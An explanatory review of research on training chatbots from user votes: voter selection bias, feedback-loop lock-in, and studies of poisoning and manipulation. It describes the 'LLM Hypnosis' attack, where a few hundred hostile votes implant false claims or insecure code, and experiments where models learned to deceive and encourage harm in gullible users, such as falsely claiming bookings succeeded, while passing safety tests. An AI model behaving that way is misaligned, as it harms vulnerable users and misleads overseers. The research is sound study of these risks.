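There is less evidence on how users who rate answers differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample was recruited online and mostly young and male, so it can't represent ChatGPT's users today. But some users seem to rate answers habitually. Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. If a company counts every rating equally, someone who rates 100 answers has as much influence as 100 people who rate one each.

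Users also vote more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and chats in which people bonded with the AI. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly what people like in those settings, even if the company then uses it to score answers to other requests.

Dissatisfied users may also stop using a chatbot, and therefore stop rating it. In the Google study, developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages in the preceding weeks, although the correlation was only 0.15. The users who remain to rate the next version may be slightly easier to please.

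On BlenderBot's website, troublemakers voted less than other users. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to pick out conversations in which more than 5% of messages were offensive or otherwise unsafe. Users in these conversations liked about 1.5% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.6% in the others.

### How a minority can win the vote

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to repay a loan early, and each sees a frank answer and a flattering one. Of these, 900 prefer the frank answer, but only mildly, and just 2% of them record a choice. The other 100 love the flattering answer, and 30% of them record theirs. The company receives 18 votes for the frank answer and 30 for the flattering one.

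In Bradley and Terry's formula, a 30:18 split in favor of the flattering answer gives it a reward advantage of ln(30/18), or 0.51. If the base model gives both answers equally often and the training pressure k is 5, the trained chatbot gives the flattering answer about 93% of the time. If everyone had voted, the frank answer would have won 900:100, and the trained chatbot would almost never have given the flattering one.

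The recorded odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' voting rates:

recorded odds = (100 / 900) × (30% / 2%) = 30 / 18

A tenth of users can outvote the rest if they are more than nine times as likely to vote, and collecting more votes does not change this.

A bias in who votes does less harm if it affects every answer equally. If dissatisfied users are always ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, every answer's odds of a thumbs-up fall by the same factor. The ranking of the answers and the gaps between their rewards stay the same. Training goes wrong when the bias varies from answer to answer, for example because flattering answers prompt people to vote and frank ones don't.

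Even a uniform bias can mislead a company about how good its chatbot is. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated voters on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Depending on the strength of the selection bias, the share of positive votes differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points.

Vote counts alone aren't enough to determine the size of such an error. If 30% of votes are positive, it may be that 30% of users are satisfied and everyone is equally likely to vote, or that 90% are satisfied and the dissatisfied are 21 times as likely to vote. Morandi and Viswanathan's statistical models were off by 22 to 33 points when they had little information about voting habits, and by 4 to 13 points when they started from rough estimates of them. The researchers suggest getting these estimates from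 a product's own logs. But the logged ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up also depends on how many users are satisfied, which is what the company is trying to find out.

Slightly under half of real users' votes on BlenderBot's messages were positive, but crowdworkers judged 83% of a sample of its messages to be good. They also approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked. The users may still have been right, since they knew what they had wanted from the conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported much closer agreement in an earlier check, where crowdworkers agreed with users on 79% of dislikes and 70% of likes. Votes are therefore informative about individual messages, but the overall share of thumbs-up is a poor measure of a chatbot's quality.

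### A few hundred votes on one topic

The loan example assumes that everyone votes honestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether one dishonest user could change what a chatbot tells everyone. The imagined attacker can only send messages and vote on the replies, and can't edit the training data or write the chatbot's answers.

Votes can reinforce only what a chatbot has already said, so an attacker first leads the chatbot to make a false statement in a contrived conversation, then rewards that statement with votes. After training, the change also affects the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions on the same subject.

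The researchers tested this on Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They simulated ordinary users with examples from a public preference dataset.

In the first test, the false statements were about an animal that doesn't exist, and 10% of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. The model favoured the false answer on 5% of test questions before training and on 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. This rose to 97% when the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, so limiting the attacker to votes weakened the attack but didn't prevent it.

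The second test used four invented news stories about the economy and well-known companies, including one about a stock market crash. The researchers varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary votes and trained the model 240 times for each combination. With 250 to 1,000 hostile votes, the model favoured the false story 75–87% of the time, compared with about 34% with none.

Adding ordinary votes gave little protection. With 1,000 hostile votes and 2,000 ordinary ones, the false story won 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary votes it still won 73% of the time, even though the hostile share of the data had fallen from a third to about 9%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60% throughout.

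The ordinary votes probably helped so little because they were about other things. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, votes change an answer's probability only through the rewards for answers to the same question. It makes no difference how often people ask that question or how they vote on other questions. This is only an approximation, because Hilel and colleagues used a different training method and real models do generalise from one question to another. But it suggests that votes on one subject do little to offset votes on another, so a few hundred votes may be the only evidence available on an obscure subject where nobody else votes.

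Votes can also change how a chatbot writes programs. Hilel and colleagues rewarded code that switched off a security check. After training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them hostile, the model favoured the insecure code in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. The 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persist under direct preference optimisation, so they don't depend on one training method.

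It is much less clear that someone could do this to a commercial chatbot today. Zephyr dates from 2023 and seems to have been easily confused, since its error rate on the news stories was 34% before any attack. A stronger model might be harder to mislead, but the study didn't include one.

The measurement also exaggerates how often users would see the false claims. The researchers gave the model a true and a false statement and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability. Choosing at random would score 50%, so 51% on the imaginary animal means that the model no longer favored the true statement but did not consistently favor the false one either. A user who asked an open question might get either statement or neither.

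The hostile share of the data was high as well. If a company trains on a million votes, 10% is 100,000, which is a lot for one person to cast. The results suggest that the number of hostile votes matters more than their share, but the experiments stopped at 10,000 ordinary votes. They also had no filter for suspicious accounts or repeated messages and no separate reward for accuracy, either of which a company might use. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out hostile votes.

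The study is therefore good evidence that votes can insert false claims, not only change a chatbot's tone. It is weaker evidence of lasting entrenchment, because the researchers tested the model after a single round of training and did not report whether the false claims survived another round or an attempt to correct them.

### Learning which users are easily won

In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, a few people's votes change the answers everyone gets. Using simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model trained on everyone's votes can also learn to treat a few people differently.

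The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used four scenarios, and at first harmful replies could win the approval of all the simulated users.

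| Scenario | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users discuss a harmful temptation, such as drug use, with a therapist-like chatbot | Encourage it |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge them towards it |
| Users ask political questions that reveal their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

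These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with a mixture of users. The model received a short description of each user. Some descriptions suggested a person who was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others suggested a person who made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement.

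Even when this group was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage its members' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even without being told that these users were gullible.

The same solution helps explain this, because its "question" includes everything the model can see about the user. If that information distinguishes the two groups, the best-scoring policy gives each group the answers it rewards, however small the group is. A group's small size matters mainly because the model has fewer examples to learn from. Paid raters are usually harder to exploit in this way, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer.

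The training procedure may also have given the 2% more influence. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated, according to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Two per cent of 160 is about three conversations, and if all three were among the ten best-rated, they would make up nearly a third of the positive examples. Real feedback could have a similar effect if only delighted and furious users rate answers.

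Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. That is harder to detect, because asking someone whether they really want to travel in bad weather can be good advice.

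All the users in the experiment were simulated. The researchers argue that at least a small minority of real people could plausibly give such feedback. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows how large the minority is or whether their messages would identify them as clearly as the simulated users' messages did. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

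Eshuijs and colleagues have since tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a different training method and three of the scenarios. Half of their simulated users were easily won over, so they didn't repeat the 2% test. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy scenario (a rank correlation of −0.84) but grow in the scenarios about advice and politics (+0.81 and +0.72).

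Based on further tests, the researchers attribute this reversal to features of the scenarios, such as whether the chatbot has the role of a therapist and whether it must infer what the user wants from their writing style. The combination is worrying because people normally talk to a general-purpose chatbot without a label describing their character. But the researchers tested only 11 fairly old models, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger ones that companies now deploy.

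In the therapy scenario, larger models often earned high ratings without encouraging harm, and answers could also score well by using a suitable tone or giving more personal advice. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't necessarily make a model exploit people. The outcome depends partly on which kinds of pleasing answers the model already tends to write.

### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful plans in half of its conversations with 2% of users, and never with anyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, the overall rate is 1%, and a random check of 100 conversations has about a one in three chance of missing them all. The average satisfaction rating may rise, because the affected users like what they hear.

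Standard tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from users, 2% of whom were easily won over. It scored no differently from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests lacked the cues that triggered its harmful replies. Hilel and colleagues' general knowledge test had a similar weakness, because a few false beliefs about one subject barely affect a score that covers many.

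An average can also hide a problem that affects many users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. For the twelfth, the developers used a reward model to compare its replies with the previous version's. The new replies won 70.7% of the time on conversations from users but only 43.7% on conversations from inside the company. Weighted equally, these figures average 57%, well within the 50–65% range of successful versions. But when users tried the new version, the number of people using the chatbot hardly changed and use per person fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard on a reward model fitted to user conversations, and they now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning.

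## Do repeated rounds of training on users' choices lock an answer in?

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta built between January 2024 and September 2025. After finishing each version, the developers collected new conversations with it and used some of them to train the next. In this feedback loop, a model's answers shape the feedback that trains its next version. A preference that shifts a chatbot's answers slightly in each round might shift them a long way over fifteen. The loop would end in lock-in if one answer or belief came to dominate and contrary evidence no longer dislodged it.

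Researchers have proved that a model repeatedly trained only on those of its own answers that users choose eventually gives only the highest-rated answers. Including other data prevents this, and real training uses a lot of it, so the proofs describe an extreme case.

### A loop with nothing but users' choices

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four pictures for each request and lets them enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs after people have selected among them in this way.

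In each round of their loop, the model produces K candidates and a user picks one. The chance of picking candidate A is e^(r_A) divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model then learns to imitate the picked candidates, and its training data includes neither the rejected candidates nor any reward scores.

With very many candidates, one round multiplies each answer's probability by e^r and divides by the average of e^r, exactly as a single RLHF run does when the training pressure k is 1. Each further round multiplies by e^r again, so t rounds have the same effect as one RLHF run with k = t. Repeatedly imitating users' choices is therefore enough to produce strong optimisation pressure, even if each round applies little.

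If a model gives two answers equally often and people prefer the first by 60:40, the first answer's share rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten. Single runs with k = 1 and k = 10 would produce the same shares.

Progress slows down because the loop uses up the variety that it feeds on. Write M for the average of e^r over the model's answers and V for its variance. The reweighting makes the next average equal to the average of e^(2r) divided by M. Since the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average,

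M_next = (V + M²) / M = M + V / M

In the example, e^r can be set at 1.5 for the first answer and 1 for the second, because only the ratio matters. M starts at 1.25 and V at 0.0625, and the first round raises M by 0.05. After ten rounds nearly all the answers are the same, V is about 0.004, and the next round raises M by less than 0.003. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidates K, each round raises M by at least (K − 1)/K times V, divided by the largest e^r. Because M can never exceed the largest e^r, the gains must shrink toward zero, and so must the variance V.

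If the rounds continue indefinitely, only the answers with the highest reward remain. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they all remain in the same relative proportions as in the original model, so the loop can end with more than one wording.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500, using an image classifier in place of users. When they favoured pictures the classifier identified as aeroplanes, the generator was making almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second test they favoured any picture the classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the object. The numbers of each kind still became increasingly unequal, presumably because some objects are easier to identify than others. A preference for clarity can therefore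 entrench particular content even when nobody asked for that content.

### The number of candidates and the mix of users

A chatbot usually shows one answer and occasionally two, so users have far fewer answers to choose from than the formula assumes. Users can't select when they see only one candidate, and when they see K candidates, an answer's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round. If Midjourney's users see four pictures at a time, a kind of picture that makes up 0.1% of the output needs at least five rounds to make up half.

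When users see two answers, the first answer wins if both candidates happen to be that answer, and 60% of the time if the candidates differ. A share of p therefore becomes

p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p(1.2 − 0.2p)

Starting from 50%, this gives 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten. The loop is slower but still heads for 100%.

The outcome also depends on whether everyone leans slightly towards the first answer or users are divided into two groups with firm tastes. Suppose 60% of people always want coffee recommended and 40% always want tea. If they see very many candidates, everyone finds their favourite, and every later model recommends coffee 60% of the time. If they see four candidates, coffee's share settles at about 68%. If they see only two, the model eventually recommends only coffee, because tea drinkers who see coffee twice have to choose it.

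Divided tastes can therefore protect a minority answer, as long as the minority gets the chance to pick it. A company that fits one reward model to everyone's votes loses this protection, because the reward gap doesn't show whether users are divided. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to users with different preferences. It proves that the loop converges in some settings that the usual proof methods can't handle, and identifies conditions under which the loop is stable or unstable.

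Repeated training can leave a model with only one answer even without users' choices. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that a language model trained repeatedly on its own unselected outputs ends up with a single outcome. Which outcome remains depends on the outputs each round happens to include, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. An answer that starts with a 10% share would thus have a 10% chance. Selection makes the popular answer reliably the one that remains.

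### How outside data changes the outcome

The loop behaves very differently when each round includes reference data, meaning training data from a fixed source that does not depend on the model's own past outputs. Suppose half of each round's data comes from a source that contains the two answers equally often, and the other half comes from users choosing among many candidates. The first answer's share becomes

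p_next = ½ · ½ + ½ · 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p)

The share stops changing when p_next = p. This gives 4p² + p − 2 = 0, so p is about 59%. The table compares this share with those from the loops that use less reference data or none.

| Rounds | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, 10% reference data | Many candidates, 50% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
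| 5 | 88% | 74% | 80% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 86% | 59% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Reference data sets a minimum share for the less popular answer. If half of the training data is reference data, and half of that contains the less popular answer, its share can't fall below 25%, however strongly users prefer the other answer. If they prefer the other answer 90:10, the share settles at 27%. A small amount of reference data stops one answer from taking over entirely, but with 10% reference data, the more popular answer still ends up almost seven times as common as the other.

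Ferbach and colleagues prove two more general results about mixing in reference data. The model's average e^r stays above that of the reference data, so users keep some of the benefit of their choices. The model also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data if the selected answers make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates users choose from. That means less than half for pairs and less than a quarter for four candidates. In their image experiment, a mixture of two-thirds real pictures and one-third selected ones kept the ten kinds of object in roughly equal proportions, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

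A related result covers loops in which nobody selects anything. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derive a limit on how far errors build up over i generations when a share α of the data is real. One part of the limit grows in proportion to

(1 − (1 − α)^i) / α

When the share of real data in each generation (α) is close to zero, this factor is close to the number of generations (i), so errors can add up with every generation. The factor never exceeds 10 when α is 10%, or 2 when α is half. The amount of real data matters less than having a constant share of it in every generation.

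Reference data can contain errors, however, and it protects them from users' choices just as it protects correct answers. If half of the reference data in the example explained an aeroplane's lift by the equal-time myth, the myth would always make up at least a quarter of the model's answers, even if every user voted against it.

### When users' tastes follow the model

So far users' preferences have stayed the same from round to round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them drift towards whatever the model produces. In their theory, each answer has a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and users' tastes are a matching list of weights, w. An answer's reward depends on how well its features match those tastes, and a number τ sets how sharply users choose between answers with different rewards. After each round,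 tastes move part of the way towards the new model's average output:

w_next = (1 − β) · w + β · (average features of the new model's answers)

The number β sets how fast tastes change. Assuming that tastes change this way makes a large difference to the theory, but real users' views may not shift like this.

Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time, but users prefer answer B by 60:40. If tastes are fixed and users see many candidates, the odds of A fall by a third each round, and B overtakes it in the sixth. If tastes instead move halfway towards the model's output after each round, with τ = 2 and answers that share no features, users prefer A by about 63:37 after one round, and B never catches up. If tastes move only 1% of the way each round, B still wins, so the outcome depends on how fast users' tastes change relative to the model.

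With no reference data, every answer can be an end state in this theory, where the model gives only that answer and users have come to like exactly what it gives. Wei and colleagues prove that an answer with a large enough head start will reach this state, which they call "winner lock-in". They also write, more loosely, that any item users even slightly prefer eventually dominates. The example contradicts this, since users began by preferring B. The proof also requires a very large head start. For answers with no features in common, A must begin with more than 87.5% of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it. A smaller head start may be enough, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

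Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users approach a single stable outcome wherever they begin. The proof again requires a very large share of reference data, more than five-sixths even if users choose almost at random. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, users' choices would have to supply fewer than one training example in ten billion. The researchers describe these limits as worst cases, and their experiments needed far less reference data.

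In the main experiment, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those 5,000. When the simulated users began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by preferring cats, cats became dominant. If half of the data were real pictures, spread evenly over the ten kinds, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. With 90% real pictures, all ten kinds stayed nearly equal, whichever kind the users preferred at the start.

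Wei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using news articles on four topics. When simulated readers liked sport, its share of the output rose above 90% within ten rounds. The same happened with science and technology when readers liked that topic, and reference data again limited the preferred topic's share. The results were messier than the theory predicts. GPT-2 produced the topics unequally even when its training data was balanced, and their shares fluctuated from round to round.

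These experiments support the claims about selection and reference data, but provide less evidence about drifting tastes. In the main runs, the simulated users' tastes changed by only 1% per round, so they behaved almost like users with fixed preferences. The runs also began with the same balanced generator and differed in what users liked, so they don't test whether an answer can win because the model already gives it more often. When tastes changed by 30% per round, aeroplanes took over more slowly because users' tastes at first followed the varied pictures they saw.

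The simulated preferences were also extreme. At τ = 5, users chose an aeroplane over another picture by roughly 140:1. The reweighting formula predicts that this would raise aeroplanes from 10% to over 90% in one round, but the generator took most of the experiment to get there. At τ = 1, a preference of about 2.7:1, the formula predicts that aeroplanes would dominate after about five rounds, but the mix of pictures stayed close to balanced for all 20. Real training can evidently be much slower than the theory predicts. One reason may be that each round kept half of the pictures, few of which were aeroplanes at first.

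The researchers also tested whether choosing the reference data carefully could reduce the amount needed. They wanted to keep each of four rare kinds of picture above 8% of the output. Reference data spread evenly over all ten kinds left the four at 5.9–7.7%, even when it made up half of each round's data. When it made up only a third but consisted almost entirely of the four rare kinds, they ended at 8.4–11.3%. This second mix cost slightly more in total, because the researchers assumed that rare pictures are more expensive to collect.

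### Whether a later correction would work

All these theorems cover entrenchment in the sense of an answer becoming more probable. Because each round produces a new model, they also cover persistence across updates, but only when the new model copies the old one's selected answers.

In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, an answer can stay dominant after users stop preferring it. If the first answer has reached a 98% share when users become indifferent, it stays at 98% in each new model because nothing pushes it back down. But if half of each round's data is evenly balanced reference data, the gap between the answer's share and 50% halves every round.

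An answer that persists in this way can still be corrected. If users come to prefer the second answer by 60:40, the next ten rounds undo the previous ten. A correction can fail only if the right answer has become too rare for users to find. After 20 rounds in the original example, the less popular answer makes up about one in 3,300. A training set of a few thousand examples might contain none, and a model that copied it perfectly would never give that answer again. A real model might still produce it by generalising from other text, and a company could always write the answer itself.

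In Wei and colleagues' theory, once the model gives almost nothing but one answer and users have grown to like it, a small correction fades because users keep choosing the old answer and the model returns to it. A company can still break the lock-in by adding enough reference data to every round. The effect of a single batch of corrected examples might disappear within a few rounds, but including those examples in every round would permanently keep the corrected answer above some minimum share of the model's answers.

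### When models learn from each other

Developers also train models on text and pictures that other companies' models produced. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models, each with its own users. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and outputs that users have selected, and some of the outputs come from the other model. The researchers prove that both models stabilize if each uses enough real data.

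They then ask what happens when one model's developers use more human selection. In a single isolated loop, this always moves the model towards what its users want, but with two models it can move it away. The selected data may include outputs that the other model's users shaped to suit different tastes. Even if the selection itself favours what the first model's users want, its effects pass through the other model and are changed before they return to the first.

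Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a caption writer and an image generator that learn from each other. Users' choices push the captions one unit towards a quality they want and one unit away from another. The images adapt to the captions, then the captions adapt to the images. If the two reached a balance, each unit of selection would have left the captions half a unit worse on the quality users wanted. However, repeated training would never reach that balance with the numbers given, because a small departure from it can grow by a factor of about 1.6 every round. The example therefore shows that the equations allow a reversal, but not that a working system would end up there.

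An experiment with two image generators is better evidence, because both models stabilised. A formula standing in for users gave higher scores to warm colours for one model and to cool colours for the other. Half of each model's training data was real and half was selected. The researchers gave the warm-colour model an extra 2,000 selected pictures per round, raising the selected share to 60%. This improved its score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but lowered it when more than that did. When the two models trained very heavily on each other's pictures, neither model scored well, and more selection made little difference.

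Zhang and colleagues call these experiments stress tests. The preferences were directly opposed, and some of the resulting pictures were almost a single colour. The users of two chatbot companies probably have much more in common. The finding still matters for entrenchment because it means one company's votes can influence another company's model, and the second company may not be able to restore what its own users want by collecting more votes.

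Such influence can also escape notice. In another test, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved, by its own standard, on the kind of text the other handled. A company that checked only the models' scores on their own tasks would have seen almost no effect.

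### How closed real loops are

The effect of training on users' choices builds up over rounds only if each round starts from the previous round's model. If a company returns to the same base model each time, and users' preferences and the strength of the training stay the same, the popular answer's share is no larger in the tenth round than in the first. Ferbach and colleagues point out that people select which generated material to post online, and later models train on the web, so even a new base model isn't entirely free of people's earlier choices.

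In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much the starting point matters. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters and chose between the answers in each pair, and a small reward model learned from those choices. They checked for overoptimisation, where the chatbot scores high on the small reward model but not on the larger one.

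Repeated rounds of training mostly helped. Overoptimisation declined from round to round because each new batch of ratings covered the kinds of answers the latest model was giving. Combining the ratings from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable method. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had gone wrong, which is a modest example of lock-in.

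Fresh ratings can therefore correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences incorrectly, but they can't correct flaws in the preferences themselves. In this experiment, the simulated raters defined what counted as a good answer. If raters like flattery, the same process will learn that preference more accurately with each round.

Meta's loop shows how much outside material a real company can add. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the main reward came from paid annotators' preferences because users' reactions were too noisy, even after filtering. The developers rebuilt their training examples for each version from recent conversations. They used predicted user reactions (continuing the conversation or giving a thumbs-up) only to help select those examples. That step resembles Ferbach and colleagues' loop because the next version imitates answers that scored well, but it was one part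 of a larger process.

The developers also guarded against repetition. They capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%, removed near-duplicate prompts, and filtered out comparisons between answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis. They changed their questions for annotators as new faults appeared, but always asked whether an answer was "templated", meaning it reused a pattern or phrase from other answers. This was one of the two faults they saw most often, although the report doesn't establish whether the loop caused it.

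Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased both the number of people using the chatbot, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used it, by up to 19.4%. These increases don't show whether the answers became less varied, because a chatbot with a narrower range of answers might also attract more use.

None of these studies followed a particular answer through repeated rounds of training on real users' choices. The experiments that tracked what became dominant used classifiers and formulas instead of people, and their only language models were small. The theory also assumes that users keep choosing between the same answers, but real users keep asking new questions. Users can reward a false claim only in rounds when someone asks about its subject, whereas they can reward a flattering tone in every round because it can appear in an answer to almost any question. Repeated training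 is therefore more likely to entrench a chatbot's manner than a specific false claim, if users' preferences for the two are equally strong.

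## Do chatbots change the preferences they are later trained on?

Wei and colleagues' theory of repeated training assumed that users come to like whatever the model gives them. If that happens with chatbots, the feedback loop changes users as well as training data. A chatbot's answers would change what people believe or like, and those people would then give different feedback to the next version.

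A chatbot can change someone's opinions without changing how they rate its answers. For example, a person may adopt its opinion on taxes and still vote for short, friendly answers as before. Experiments show that AI can change people's judgments, though one long trial suggests that it does so far less in everyday use than in a conversation designed to persuade. There appears to be no study of whether using a chatbot changes how people rate its answers.

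### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models the whole feedback loop between people and an AI. In the model, a group of people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's current estimate, while the AI bases its estimate partly on what the people believe.

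This leads to double counting. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a medicine works, and the company trains the next version on her conversations and others like them. When that version tells her the same thing, she takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although the answer came partly from her own claim. The company then trains the following version on her more confident statements.

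Whether these echoes fade or grow depends on the product

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. The product of these three numbers is the factor by which a piece of evidence grows each time it travels from the AI to its users and back.

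If the product is 0.9, the echoes of a measurement have weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The measurement and its echoes together never count for more than ten times what the measurement should. People become overconfident, but new measurements keep arriving and everyone's belief still converges on the truth. If the product is 1.1, an echo is about 117 times as strong as the original after 50 trips. The earliest evidence has made the most trips, so it outweighs everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if the product is at most 1 and have no chance of converging on it if the product is greater than 1.

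With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 cross the threshold. For a chatbot with millions of users, lock-in would be unavoidable only if the AI gave each person the same weight regardless of how many users there are. A system that averages its users' views gives each of them a weight of about 1/(N − 1). The product is then λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own. The researchers acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows.

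The theorem also guarantees only that the group's final belief won't be exactly right. The belief may still be very close to the truth, because it averages many people's early measurements, whose errors are independent in the model and partly cancel out. The danger would be greater if most people began with the same mistake, such as the equal-time myth about a wing's lift, but the model doesn't include shared mistakes.

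To study beliefs expressed in words, the researchers simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum about one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the same model played an expert who read all 100 opinions and announced an overall view. The simulated people then revised their opinions based on how much the researchers had set them to trust the expert.

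On all four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9.

Simple averaging would have left them near 0.5, so the shift to an extreme must come from how the model summarises or revises opinions. The shift may reflect GPT-4.1 nano's behaviour more than people's. Unlike real people, the simulated people received no new evidence from outside the loop.

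### Did users' messages become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 WildChat conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They reasoned that if each new version learned users' ideas and repeated them back, users' messages would become less varied after an update.

A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the conversations. The researchers arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and measured variety as

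D = 1 − ln( average of |T| / |B| ) / ln |T|

where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |B| is the size of the smallest branch containing both of two concepts picked at random from the messages. If the two concepts are always unrelated, that branch is the whole tree and D is 1. If they are always identical, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the two always share a branch of 1,000. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

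Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all concepts, variety fell for both models.

They then tested whether the trend changed on the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the slope decreased each time, meaning that variety began to fall faster or rise more slowly. This is a weaker result than the "sudden but sustained drops" in the paper's abstract. For the last GPT-3.5 update, the result depended on the measure, and on one measure variety rose (p = 0.06).

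A change in who was using the website could produce the same pattern. To address this, the researchers followed individuals among the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language, conversation length and other factors. Updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two (p = 0.030 and 0.035). This is weak evidence, because one or two of six tests can easily reach this level by chance. On those two measures and the main one (p = 0.07), the decline was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per update.

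Even if the decline is real, something other than a feedback loop may have caused it. A new version may answer differently, which leads people to write different follow-up messages. People may also have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other. Among light users, variety rose with use, perhaps because those who found the chatbot unhelpful left. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety fell.

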